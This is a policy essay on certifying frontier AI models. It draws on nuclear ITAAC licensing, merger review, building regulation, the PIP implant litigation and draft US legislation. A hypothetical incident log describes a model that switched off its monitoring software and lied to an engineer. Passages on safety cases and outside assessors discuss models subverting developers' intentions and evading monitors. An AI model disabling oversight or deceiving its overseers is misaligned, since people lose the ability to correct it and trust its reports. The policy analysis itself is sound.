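The closest existing model is the American system for starting up a new nuclear reactor. Under the older two-step process, a company needed a permit to build the plant and then a separate licence to operate it. Opponents could contest the operating licence after the company had paid for construction. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was complete in 1986 but did not get a full-power licence until 1990, largely because of a dispute over evacuation plans.

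In April 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued Part 52, a set of rules that offers one combined licence to build and operate a nuclear plant. According to Nist and Lopez-Santiago's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), one of its goals is to eliminate unnecessary delays in starting completed plants.

The combined licence contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), which the applicant proposes and NRC staff approve. NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022) explains that, by law, the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will operate it, in line with the licence and the law. So the hardest judgement, whether meeting this list is enough, comes before construction.

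eCFR's *Inspection during construction; ITAAC schedules and notifications; NRC notices* then allows the company to build "at its own risk" before the NRC has found that it meets any of the criteria. When the company completes an item, it sends a closure notice with enough information to demonstrate the result. At least 225 days before the scheduled fuel loading, it must also explain how it will complete the remaining items.

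NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* describes how staff review each closure notice, and much of this work is close to what a procedural certifier would do. The reviewer confirms that the notice quotes the criterion word for word from the current licence, that the company carried out every required activity, that the result meets the criterion, and that a company representative signed. If the licence required an inspection and an analysis and the company did only the inspection, the reviewer rejects the notice and the company must submit a new one.

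Two of the checks need more judgement. The notice must contain enough detail for an informed "reasonable person" to understand why the company thinks it has met the criterion. If the company used a method the NRC hadn't already approved, staff decide whether it rests on sound scientific, mathematical or engineering principles.

The hold point is one sentence in section 52.103(g) of the regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*. The company "shall not operate the facility until the Commission makes a finding" that it has met the criteria.

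### How Vogtle Unit 3 went through it

Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor to reach that finding through the combined licence process, according to the NRC (2022). POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone* reports that Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 and got a licensing decision in just under 48 months. The licence's list began with 875 entries, 819 from the standard AP1000 reactor design and 56 specific to the site. Amendments merged some and removed duplicates until 398 remained. By July 2022 the licence was on amendment 188, an average of about one every three weeks.

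NRC staff reviewed every closure notice but selected only about 37% of the criteria for inspection. Their inspections of the whole project produced 121 findings. Of these, 64 concerned acceptance criteria, and staff gave all 64 the lowest significance rating. The two most serious findings, in 2021, were that the company had failed to keep safety-related electrical cables far enough from other cables, and had failed to find and correct such problems promptly.

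The NRC did not class either cable finding as material to an acceptance criterion. It caught the problem because its inspectors also looked at general construction quality, and it carried out another inspection in March 2022 before closing the findings. A certifier confined to the 398 criteria might have had no grounds to refuse to sign. A drafter who copies only the list of criteria would leave out the separate inspectors, who were essential and the stronger part of the system.

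On July 29, 2022, the company sent its notice that every item was complete. Jamie Coleman, its regulatory affairs director for the new units, affirmed this and asked for the finding, which the NRC made on August 3. NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022) has two numbered paragraphs. One states that the criteria "are met" and the other gives the effective date. Andrea Veil, the NRC official who signed it, had told the commissioners two days earlier that the plant's technical specifications and licence conditions were separate requirements that the finding did not verify (Veil (2022), in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)*).

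Five days was enough because staff had been checking items for years. Staff could reopen or withdraw an earlier determination if new information suggested it was wrong (NRC (2022)). NRC's *Requirements for Maintenance of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria* (2012) also requires companies to report new information that materially changes the basis for a completed item. Southern Nuclear did so for three criteria on Unit 3.

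Even so, Nist and Lopez-Santiago found that some criteria were too restrictive or used poorly defined terms, and that the company and the NRC sometimes disagreed about what would satisfy them. Inspectors spent about 19,350 hours directly inspecting items on the Unit 3 list, 29% more than the estimated 15,000. For Unit 4, the next reactor at the site, they needed only about 10,200. The first AI developer to go through a new certification scheme should also expect extra work while everyone involved learns how to apply it.

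### A narrow right to object

Members of the public can ask for a hearing before the reactor starts, but NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* calls the opportunity "very narrow". They have 60 days from the official notice to file a request. It must make an initial showing that the plant has not met, or will not meet, at least one criterion, and that the specific consequences of that failure would prevent reasonable assurance of public safety. They can't raise environmental objections or argue that the list of criteria should have been longer.

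The NRC aims to finish the whole process in 210 days. If the hearing runs past the fuel-loading date, the reactor can still start, provided staff find that all the criteria are met and the commissioners find reasonable assurance of safety for the interim period. The newer Part 53 licensing rules, also in the eCFR, include the same kind of hearing.

This is a useful pattern for an AI statute that gives rivals or the public a right to challenge a certificate. The statute could require an objector to identify a numbered condition and produce some evidence that the file doesn't meet it. The second half of the nuclear test is less suitable, because somebody would have to judge how much the failure matters for safety. Objectors would also need the files to be published in order to use this right. The NRC publishes the companies' notices, so objectors can check them.

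### What carries over to AI

The order of work carries over well. An official with discretion approves the list, the developer knows what is on it before spending money, and the final signature concerns facts. Checking items as the developer finishes them also carries over, and would let a certifier sign within days of receiving the last document.

If the NRC finds that some criteria from an earlier permit or approved standard design are met when it issues the combined licence, its later finding does not need to cover them. Similarly, a developer training its third model in the same data centre could rely on a recent certificate for the building's security.

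The fixed design is the main feature that doesn't carry over to AI. Engineers knew what an AP1000 should look like before anyone poured concrete, so the licence could describe it in advance. An AI developer can fix its chip count and security plan before training, but it doesn't know what the model will be able to do. Vogtle needed many amendments even with a standard design, and a five-month training run is too short for a slow amendment process.

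Conditional criteria would help. Before training starts, the law or an accountable body could set two schedules:

> If the model completes 10 or fewer of the 40 tasks in every run, Schedule A applies. If it completes more than 10 in any run, Schedule B applies.

Schedule B might require tighter access controls and a separate signed decision on risk. The developer would know both sets of conditions in advance, and the certifier would only need the score to know which set to apply. This arrangement still fails if the model behaves unexpectedly in an area that the 40 tasks don't cover.

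Reactors also become dangerous at a clear point, when they are fuelled. Before then they can't melt down, so letting a company build at its own risk mostly risks the company's money. A partly trained model may already be able to write working attack code, and someone could steal it. "At its own risk" is therefore misleading for AI training, because other people bear some of the risk. And while an operator can shut down a faulty reactor, copied model weights stay in circulation.

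### When the deadline passes

A statute with a hold point has to either treat silence after a deadline as consent (deemed approval) or keep the hold in place until somebody signs. Executive Order 14409 doesn't state what happens when its thirty-day review expires.

American merger control comes close to deemed approval. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may complete the deal. An agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents, normally until 30 days after the companies have complied. After that, it can delay or block the merger only by persuading a court or getting the companies to agree to wait longer.

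The agencies can still sue after the waiting period expires, and its expiry isn't a finding that the merger is lawful. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission began sending some companies letters saying that its investigation remained open and that they would be closing the deal at their own risk.

This default makes sense for mergers. The agencies have recently received roughly 2,000 notices a year, most of them harmless, and can clear those with little work by staying silent. A court can also break up a merged company later, though at considerable cost. Frontier releases are far fewer and each matters more, so there is much less to gain from clearing them by silence.

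OpenAI nevertheless proposed deemed approval for AI in June 2026. Under its blueprint, the government's testing body, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could deploy without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that such a gate is only as strong as the evaluator's capacity, so it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or replacing the automatic green light with something like a time-limited extension. She also sees legitimate value in OpenAI's design because it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and a release.

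Suppose a certifier can check two files a month and developers submit three. After six months she has received 18 and checked 12. Under deemed approval, the other six models have gone out unchecked, while under a continued hold they are still waiting, and a developer that files now will wait about three months before she opens its file. A government that wants weak regulation can therefore underfund the certifier under deemed approval, and one that wants a moratorium without voting for it can do the same under a continued hold.

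Britain has tried the continued hold in building regulation. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator. Under "Gateway 2", work on a new high-rise residential building in England can't start until the regulator has approved the plans. The regulator's target is to decide within 12 weeks for a new building and eight for most work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to longer. If the regulator misses the target, the builder still can't start work, but can ask a government minister to decide the application instead.

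During 2025, the regulator commonly took more than six months to approve new high-rises, at least twice the statutory period. Developers complained about unclear guidance, and the regulator about poor applications. That summer, the government announced new leadership and a faster process, and the regulator set up a separate unit for new buildings. The regulator publishes its waiting times, and the latest figure is worth checking before citing Gateway 2 as a precedent.

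Gateway 2 is slow partly because it requires judgement. The building regulations say, for example, that external walls must "adequately" resist the spread of fire, and applicants and reviewers can disagree about what that takes. A certifier with a closed list should be much faster. But she would still need enough staff, and so would the laboratories that produce her test reports, because a 15-day limit on the certifier doesn't help a developer who waits four months for a test.

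For frontier releases, the continued hold is the better default, because one bad release can't be undone and a late one usually can be tolerated. It needs a way out that doesn't depend on the overworked certifier. A statute could give her 15 working days and then let the developer take the file to a second certifier, who applies the same list. Deemed approval still has a small place at the start of the process:

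> If the certifier does not list the missing documents within five working days, the file counts as complete.

This stops her from discovering a missing form on day 14. She must still refuse if one of the documents shows that the developer has not met a condition.

### What a refusal should contain

A refusal without reasons gives a developer nothing to correct or appeal. The US House bill's rules for emergency stops offer a good pattern for refusals. An emergency stop order would have to name the developer and model, describe the source of the danger with reasonable particularity, state the criteria for lifting the order, and describe any corrective action that would work.

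A procedural refusal can be shorter:

> Certification of the version with fingerprint 3f9a is refused because it does not meet condition 7. The laboratory's report of 2 June 2027 records 13 completed tasks in the second run, and the limit is 10. The version meets every other condition. This refusal is not a finding that the model is unsafe.

The fourth sentence shows that the certifier has checked the whole list. If she had no duty to check it all, she could refuse over condition 7 in June, condition 9 in July and condition 12 in August. The last sentence matters to a listed company because investors may otherwise assume that a missing signature means the certifier found a danger. She shouldn't advise on how to retrain the model, since she would then be checking her own advice next time.

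### Curing the defect

Under the nuclear rules, a company that hasn't met a criterion has two basic options. It can fix the problem and complete the item, or it can ask the NRC to change the licence, which also requires an exemption if the criterion comes from a certified standard design. An AI statute should keep both options, but the certifier can handle only the first, because a request to change a condition has to go to whoever has the power to set it.

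Many defects will be in the paperwork. If a report lacks its date, for example, the developer obtains a corrected copy from the laboratory and the certifier rechecks that item, perhaps within five working days. She shouldn't reopen conditions the file has already met unless the correction affects them.

A failed test is harder, because the developer has to change the model. The changed model is a new version with a new fingerprint, so it would get a fresh set of attempts. In the earlier example, a model had about a 20% chance of staying within the limit in all three runs. If the developer made five trivially different versions with independent results, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

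The statute therefore has to define a new version for the purpose of retesting:

> A version counts as new only if the developer has trained it for at least 10^23 operations since the failed test. The file shall include the result of every earlier test of a related version.

The figure is invented, and a determined developer could waste that much computation to get another attempt. Readers of the second sentence can still see that the model passed on its fifth try.

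### Taking a late certifier to court

A developer that is still waiting can ask a court for mandamus, an order requiring the agency to act, but the order may come too late or not at all. American courts can compel federal agencies to take action they have "unreasonably delayed". In *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), a federal appeals court listed the factors judges now use, including whether Congress set a timetable, whether health is at stake, and how an order would affect the agency's other work.

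An applicant can lose a suit over delay even when the agency has missed a statutory deadline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration had overrun its 180-day limit for deciding on generic drugs. The same court agreed that the agency was late but refused to order a faster decision for Barr, because that would only have moved the company ahead of others in the queue. A frontier developer suing an understaffed certifier could easily get the same result.

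The drafter can help by removing the certifier's control over the queue. If the statute requires her to take files in order of receipt and sets a fixed number of days, a court only has to compare dates. The statute should also say that a shortage of staff is no defence, and provide money or a second certifier so that she can comply with a court order. A court shouldn't order her to sign merely because she is late, since the developer is entitled to an answer by the deadline but to a signature only if the file meets the list.

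### Which changes void a certificate

At Vogtle, the company did not have to reopen an item after every repair. It had to notify the NRC only if it crossed one of five thresholds, such as a material error in the original notice, an engineering change that materially altered the result, or a significantly different method for checking the repaired part. This approach saves a lot of work, but words like "material" require judgement. For AI, the statute can list the changes instead:

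| Change after signature | Effect on the certificate |
| --- | --- |
| Any change to the weights | Doesn't cover the new version |
| The developer makes the weights downloadable | Void unless the certificate covered downloads |
| Customers can fine-tune the model for the first time | New tests before the feature goes live |
| The model gets a new tool or long-term memory | New tests before the feature goes live |
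| The developer changes a filter or hidden instruction | Stands for seven days, then lapses without a new passing filter test |
| An identical copy moves to another data centre | Model tests stand, but the certifier rechecks site security |
| A document in the file proves to be false | Suspended until the certifier has checked a corrected file |
| Someone finds a new way around the safeguards | Stands, but the certifier refers the problem |

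Downloads and customer fine-tuning are on the list partly because the House bill gives them as examples of a "substantial modification". The seven-day rule is a compromise. If every change to a filter voided the certificate immediately, a company that discovered an attack on Friday night would have a reason to wait until Monday to fix the filter. Under the rule, however, a careless change could weaken the filter for a week.

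The top row will annoy developers who update their models often, with some justification, because a small fix to the weights might change nothing that the tests measure. But the certifier can't tell a harmless change from a harmful one by looking at the fingerprint. The statute could let unaffected items carry over, such as site security and the list of approved accounts, so that the developer repeats only the model tests. Weekly updates are feasible if those tests take two days, but if they take a month, the developer will have to save up its changes. The legislature should know how long the tests will take before it votes.

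Finally, someone has to notice the change. Under the nuclear industry's NRC-approved guidance, a company should report within seven days any new information that undermines a completed item, or within 24 hours once it has said that everything is complete. The House bill would give outside assessors seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, but deciding that takes professional judgement. A procedural certifier needs the developer to be required to report every listed change, with a penalty for failing to, and needs the power to make unannounced checks that the live system's fingerprint matches the one on the certificate.

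## Assigning the judgements the certifier may not make

Suppose a file meets every condition on the list. One condition requires the developer to attach its incident log, and the certifier opens the log to check that it covers the right dates. She reads that the model twice switched off the software monitoring it, then lied about this to an engineer. No condition covers the log's contents, so she has to sign the certificate even though the model now frightens her.

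A statute could require the certifier to sign and stay silent about a problem, to sign and refer it to someone with the power to act, or to withhold her signature under a narrow exception.

| Instruction | Safety | Room for abuse | Legal clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign and stay silent | Worst | Almost none | Complete |
| Sign and refer | Depends on how fast the recipient acts | Small, since she can't block anything | High, if the referral doesn't affect her duty to sign |
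| Withhold under an exception | Best, if she is right | Considerable | Low |

The certifier's silence is hard to defend when she may be the only outsider who has read the log, and passing on what she saw there puts very little burden on the developer.

An exception that let her refuse on grounds such as "clear evidence of imminent danger to life" would require her to judge what is clear and what is imminent, and a developer that sued over a refusal could no longer get a court to order her to sign. Customers would also read every certificate she signed as her opinion that the model posed no imminent danger, and injured people would argue that she should have refused. She would protect herself by investigating every file, which is a regulator's job. A drafter could replace the exception with a fact, such as "the developer has reported no incident involving this version in the past 30 days",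 but that belongs on the list with the other conditions.

Signing and referring is the best of the three options, but if the certifier signs at about the same time as she refers the log, the developer can release the model before the recipient has time to act. The statute should therefore require her to refer the problem immediately and sign on the last day of her period. If she has 15 working days and reads the log on day 4, the recipient has 11 working days to act. A hostile certifier could use up the full period by referring something trivial in every file, but the developer would still get its signature on day 15. For problems she finds at the very end of the period, the statute could add three working days, once per version.

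### The PIP breast implants

The situation is different when a certifier sees evidence that a document in the file is false, because a condition might not be met. European courts spent years on a case of this kind.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to several hundred thousand women. EU law required a certificate from a notified body, a private firm that a government designates to assess products. The German firm TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and design file, which specified medical-grade silicone. PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid this from the inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP collapsed, and many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

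Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times without examining its business records or testing its implants.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court left the conditions under which a patient could claim damages to national law.

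Later rulings were mixed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nobody had established that TÜV Rheinland had evidence of non-compliance. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages for breaching its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the Court of Cassation overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the firm negligent in 2021. The EU has since tightened the rules, and notified bodies must now audit medical device manufacturers without notice at least once every five years.

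An AI drafter shouldn't leave this duty to the courts. "All the steps necessary" could mean a phone call or a six-month investigation. The statute can say what counts as a warning sign and what the certifier must do about it:

> If the certifier receives a document that contradicts one in the file, she shall not treat the condition as met until the laboratory that produced the evidence confirms in writing which document is correct.

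If the certifier learned that the test report described a different model from the one the developer was releasing, she would refuse to sign, and she would need no exception to do so. But the PIP case doesn't settle what she should do about the incident log, because the industrial silicone broke a condition already in the file and the frightening log breaks none.

### Writing the duty to refer

Under the FRONTIER Act, the US House bill, licensed IVOs would assess the largest developers. An IVO "may" refer any violation of the bill's assessment rules to the Attorney General, but it "shall" refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

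The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary says an IVO must tell the Secretary when it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The operative text is narrower, and the duty applies only if the IVO determines that the model "fails to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in a way that poses such a risk. Whether a model fails that test depends on whether its benefits outweigh its risks, so an IVO that saw an imminent risk but expected even larger benefits would have no duty to tell the Secretary.

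The 72-hour deadline also starts from the IVO's determination, so an IVO that took three weeks to reach one would still be on time. The same weakness affects the seven-day deadline for reporting that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, although that report must also include an assessment of whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe.

A procedural certifier can't use this trigger, because she has no power to weigh benefits against risks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, has a better one. Its examiners must immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm they observe that neither the federal standards nor the developer's own framework addresses. A version for the certifier could say:

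> If the certifier sees evidence of a possible risk to life that no condition covers, she shall send it to the Secretary within 24 hours of seeing it. She shall not investigate it. The Secretary shall reply in writing within five working days, stating what action will follow and why.

"Possible risk to life" is vague, and two certifiers might disagree about whether to send a particular log. The vagueness matters less here than in a condition, because a referral doesn't decide anything. The House bill doesn't require the Secretary to answer a referral, so the reply is an addition. The bill requires the Secretary to report to Congress on emergency orders, but not on referrals that didn't lead to one.

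The recipient should be outside the company. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees raised an alarm with top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations, and the executives ignored them. The employees worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing.

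The statute should also override confidentiality agreements. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Whoever is right, a certifier shouldn't have to wonder whether sending a log to the Secretary breaches her contract. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November already work under confidentiality restrictions. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.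 That rule may be reasonable for publication, but it shouldn't apply to a confidential warning to the government.

### The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders

Section 8 of the House bill would let the Secretary respond to a referral by suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use, on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could be partial, for instance banning only customer fine-tuning or allowing use only while a certain filter is running. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

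| Stage | What it requires | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, after notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Hearing | The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order | Developer applies within 10 days, Secretary decides within 30 days of that |
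| Final order | A written finding with its factual basis and main reasons | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Request to lift the order | The risk has passed, or the developer has met the criteria stated in the order | Answer within 14 days |
| Court review | The final order must not be arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Court sets a schedule within 10 days |

A developer could therefore be shut down for 135 days before the first renewal, and the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

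The checks on the Secretary are weakest while an order is provisional. The Trahan summary mentions "exclusive judicial review" in the federal district court in Washington but omits that no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The only exception is a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted nineteen days, so an order of the same length under section 8 could begin and end without ordinary court review. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse and never issued a final one, the developer might never get to challenge it in court. There would still be a hearing, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would conduct it.

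The bill also defines imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of harm that is still far off, so many frontier models could meet it on an ordinary day.

ARI would bring in a judge much sooner. Under its blueprint, an emergency order takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If it does, the order stays in force while the court hears the case quickly, but only for a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Three days is very little time to prepare a technical case about a new model, but the government only has to file by then and can prove its case later. This is the better check, and a drafter could combine it with the House bill's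 written findings and criteria for lifting an order.

In return for these powers, the House bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have stopped the June directive, although officials could try to justify a similar one on other grounds.

Even a quick government order takes hours or days. OpenAI has a much faster internal rule, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They don't have to prove danger first. A certifier could check compliance by comparing the times of alerts and pauses in a tamper-proof log, but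 the developer's staff would decide which alarms were false.

### Who makes the other judgements

| Judgement | Suitable body | Standard of decision | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting and revising criteria | A regulator such as the bill's Under Secretary | The list addresses the known dangers, and certifiers can apply it consistently | Public comment, court review, fixed review dates |
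| Granting a waiver | A senior official at the regulator | The alternative is at least as safe as the condition | Published reasons and an expiry date |
| Accepting a safety case | A named government official, after the company's own reviewers | The remaining risk is acceptable for this run or release | Written dissent, and a new decision when the facts change |
| Resolving a technical dispute | An expert panel with no stake in the result | The evidence supports one result or method better than the other | Written reasons and a deadline |
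| Ordering an emergency stop | A cabinet-level official | Evidence of imminent catastrophic harm | Automatic expiry and early court review |

**Criteria.** The House bill would set the criteria through ordinary federal rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final choice. Developers have to take part because they know the most about their models, but they shouldn't have the final word. For this reason, ARI's blueprint separates giving input on the criteria from writing them. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027. Its standards could be useful drafts for a regulator to accept or reject.

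ARI would also stop the regulator from lowering the safety margin when it revises the standards. The regulator could still relax a technical requirement if better science made the same margin cheaper to achieve. This protects against lobbying, but a regulator that set a pointless requirement by mistake would have to prove that removing it didn't reduce safety. The certifier should contribute only an annual report on which conditions caused disputes. She shouldn't vote on the list of conditions, since she might then favour ones that are easy to check.

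**Waivers.** Suppose test 17 on the legal list needs an old software interface that a new model doesn't support. The developer can't run the test, so the certifier has to refuse certification. In aviation, a company that asks the US Federal Aviation Administration for an exemption from a safety rule must explain why granting it would benefit the public, and either why it wouldn't reduce safety or how the company would provide an equal level of safety by other means. An AI regulator could similarly approve a substitute for test 17.

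When the regulator grants a waiver, the certificate must read "condition 7 met under waiver 12", not just "condition 7 met". If the regulator grants three waivers for the same condition, the statute could require it to revise the condition, because the condition itself is probably the problem.

Some waivers are predictable enough to be written as rules. The House bill would let a developer postpone publishing its transparency report on a confidential deployment for security reasons, if it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time of deployment. Nobody would have to grant the waiver, and a certifier could check the delivery date.

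When listed laboratories disagree about a test result, the statute could require a third laboratory to repeat the test and the certifier to use the middle result. Suppose a model fails if it completes more than 10 of the 40 tasks, and one laboratory reports 9 while another reports 12. If the third laboratory reports 11, the model fails, and the certifier doesn't have to judge which laboratory was right.

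This doesn't work when the laboratories disagree about method, such as how to determine whether the model cheated. An expert panel should decide those disputes, and the certifier should apply its decision. The House bill partly provides for this by letting the Under Secretary order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. ARI goes further and would halt development or deployment until any dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. That is a sensible default for serious risks, but it lets a regulator prolong the halt by stalling, so the panel needs a short deadline and enough staff to meet it.

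### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

The largest judgement the certifier must leave to someone else is whether a safety case is good enough. Safety cases came to frontier AI from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in terms of deployment in a given context.

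On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to a stage well before deployment. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It did not propose requiring a full safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

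The documents would cover three kinds of protection: training that discourages bad behaviour, sandboxes that contain the model, and live monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes what happens next:

1. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk.
2. The training team responds to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
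4. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

The company's oversight committee would see the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

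The dissent report is the best part of the proposal, because it gives somebody the job of finding faults. The individual vetoes are valuable too, but all the named reviewers are senior managers at the same company, under the same commercial pressure. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case. A research head could therefore be reviewing a run he or she is responsible for. thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well. He thinks the proposal would be a large improvement, but that even the full list wouldn't be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

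Outside assessors could test parts of the argument. Apollo, for instance, is to assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors would detect it. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the assessors' access is too narrow, partly because none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

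### Certifying that someone accepted the case

A certifier can confirm that the right person accepted a safety case without reading the argument. Her certificate could say:

> The file contains version 3 of the safety case for training run R-207. The Under Secretary accepted that version on 4 May 2027, for training up to 6 × 10^25 operations. The dissent report and the training team's reply are in the file. No listed reviewer has recorded a veto. The certifier has not assessed whether the safety case is sound.

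The certifier checks that the fingerprint of the accepted document matches the one in the file, that the signer held the office on that date, that the acceptance covers this run, and that nobody has withdrawn it. The limit on operations matters because a model can gain abilities during training, so an acceptance based on an early checkpoint shouldn't last for the whole run. The stage also matters, because an official might reasonably accept a run in a sandbox with no internet connection but reject the release of the same model.

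If the Under Secretary accepts the case "provided that monitoring improves", the certifier will have to judge whether monitoring has improved. The statute should therefore allow only unconditional acceptances, or require the Under Secretary to sign again once the developer has satisfied the condition.

The accepting official should work for the government, because an acceptance by OpenAI's own head of safety would show only that the company has convinced itself. Similarly, ARI's blueprint would allow accredited private firms to check whether a developer follows its framework, but would never delegate the judgement that the framework is adequate.

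### Whether anyone is left responsible

Critics can fairly object that this division of work lets everyone disclaim responsibility. After a disaster, the certifier can say that she only checked the list, and the regulator can say that the list was the best available. The official who accepted the safety case can blame incomplete evidence, and the Secretary can say that no referral arrived. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of "many hands" in 1980. In a severe example, the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire reported in 2024 that those involved in choosing the tower's cladding had each thought its safety was someone else's responsibility.

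The House bill would make the problem worse by protecting IVOs from lawsuits. If a model assessed by a licensed IVO caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its obligations under the section and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. ARI opposes immunity for verifiers once the system depends on their work, arguing that it would protect them from the consequences of their own negligence.

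A procedural certifier can still prevent the gap the inquiry found. If each firm assumes that another has judged the cladding safe, the building goes up without anyone having judged it. A certifier who can't sign without a named person's decision on this version and this use would discover that it was missing. An official who has to answer every referral in writing can't later claim not to have known.

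This reply works only if the people making the judgements take them seriously. A busy official could accept a 300-page safety case after reading only the summary, and the certificate would look the same. Requiring the official to give written reasons that address the dissent report would make this harder, though not impossible. Legal liability should follow the same division. The certifier should be liable for false statements of fact, and the official for the decision to accept the risk. The developer should remain liable for harm its model causes, regardless of what anyone else has signed.

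## Choosing between a public official and a private auditor

A statute that makes the certifier liable for false statements of fact must also identify the certifier. It could name a single official with a couple of assistants, or give the job to a unit inside an agency such as CAISI. It could license private auditors to sign certificates themselves. It could also have a private auditor do the checking and an official sign the certificate based on the auditor's report.

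| | Single named official | Agency unit | Licensed private auditor | Private check, official signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Enough for documents, thin for tests | Broad, if the agency can hire | Broad, at market salaries | The auditor's, plus a little in government |
| Access to secrets | Easy to clear one person | Good, but more people know | Needs clearances, and may work for a rival developer | The official may need only the findings |
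| Cost | Very low | High, mostly to taxpayers | High, usually to the developer | Highest, though the official's share is small |
| Speed | Fast until she is ill or overloaded | Depends on the budget | Can grow with demand | One extra step |
| Accountability | Very clear | Clear for the agency, less so for individuals | Mainly through contracts and the licence | Clear if each signs only for their own work |
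| Exposure to capture | Pressure from politicians | The same, plus budget cuts and job offers | Pressure from the client | Both kinds of pressure |

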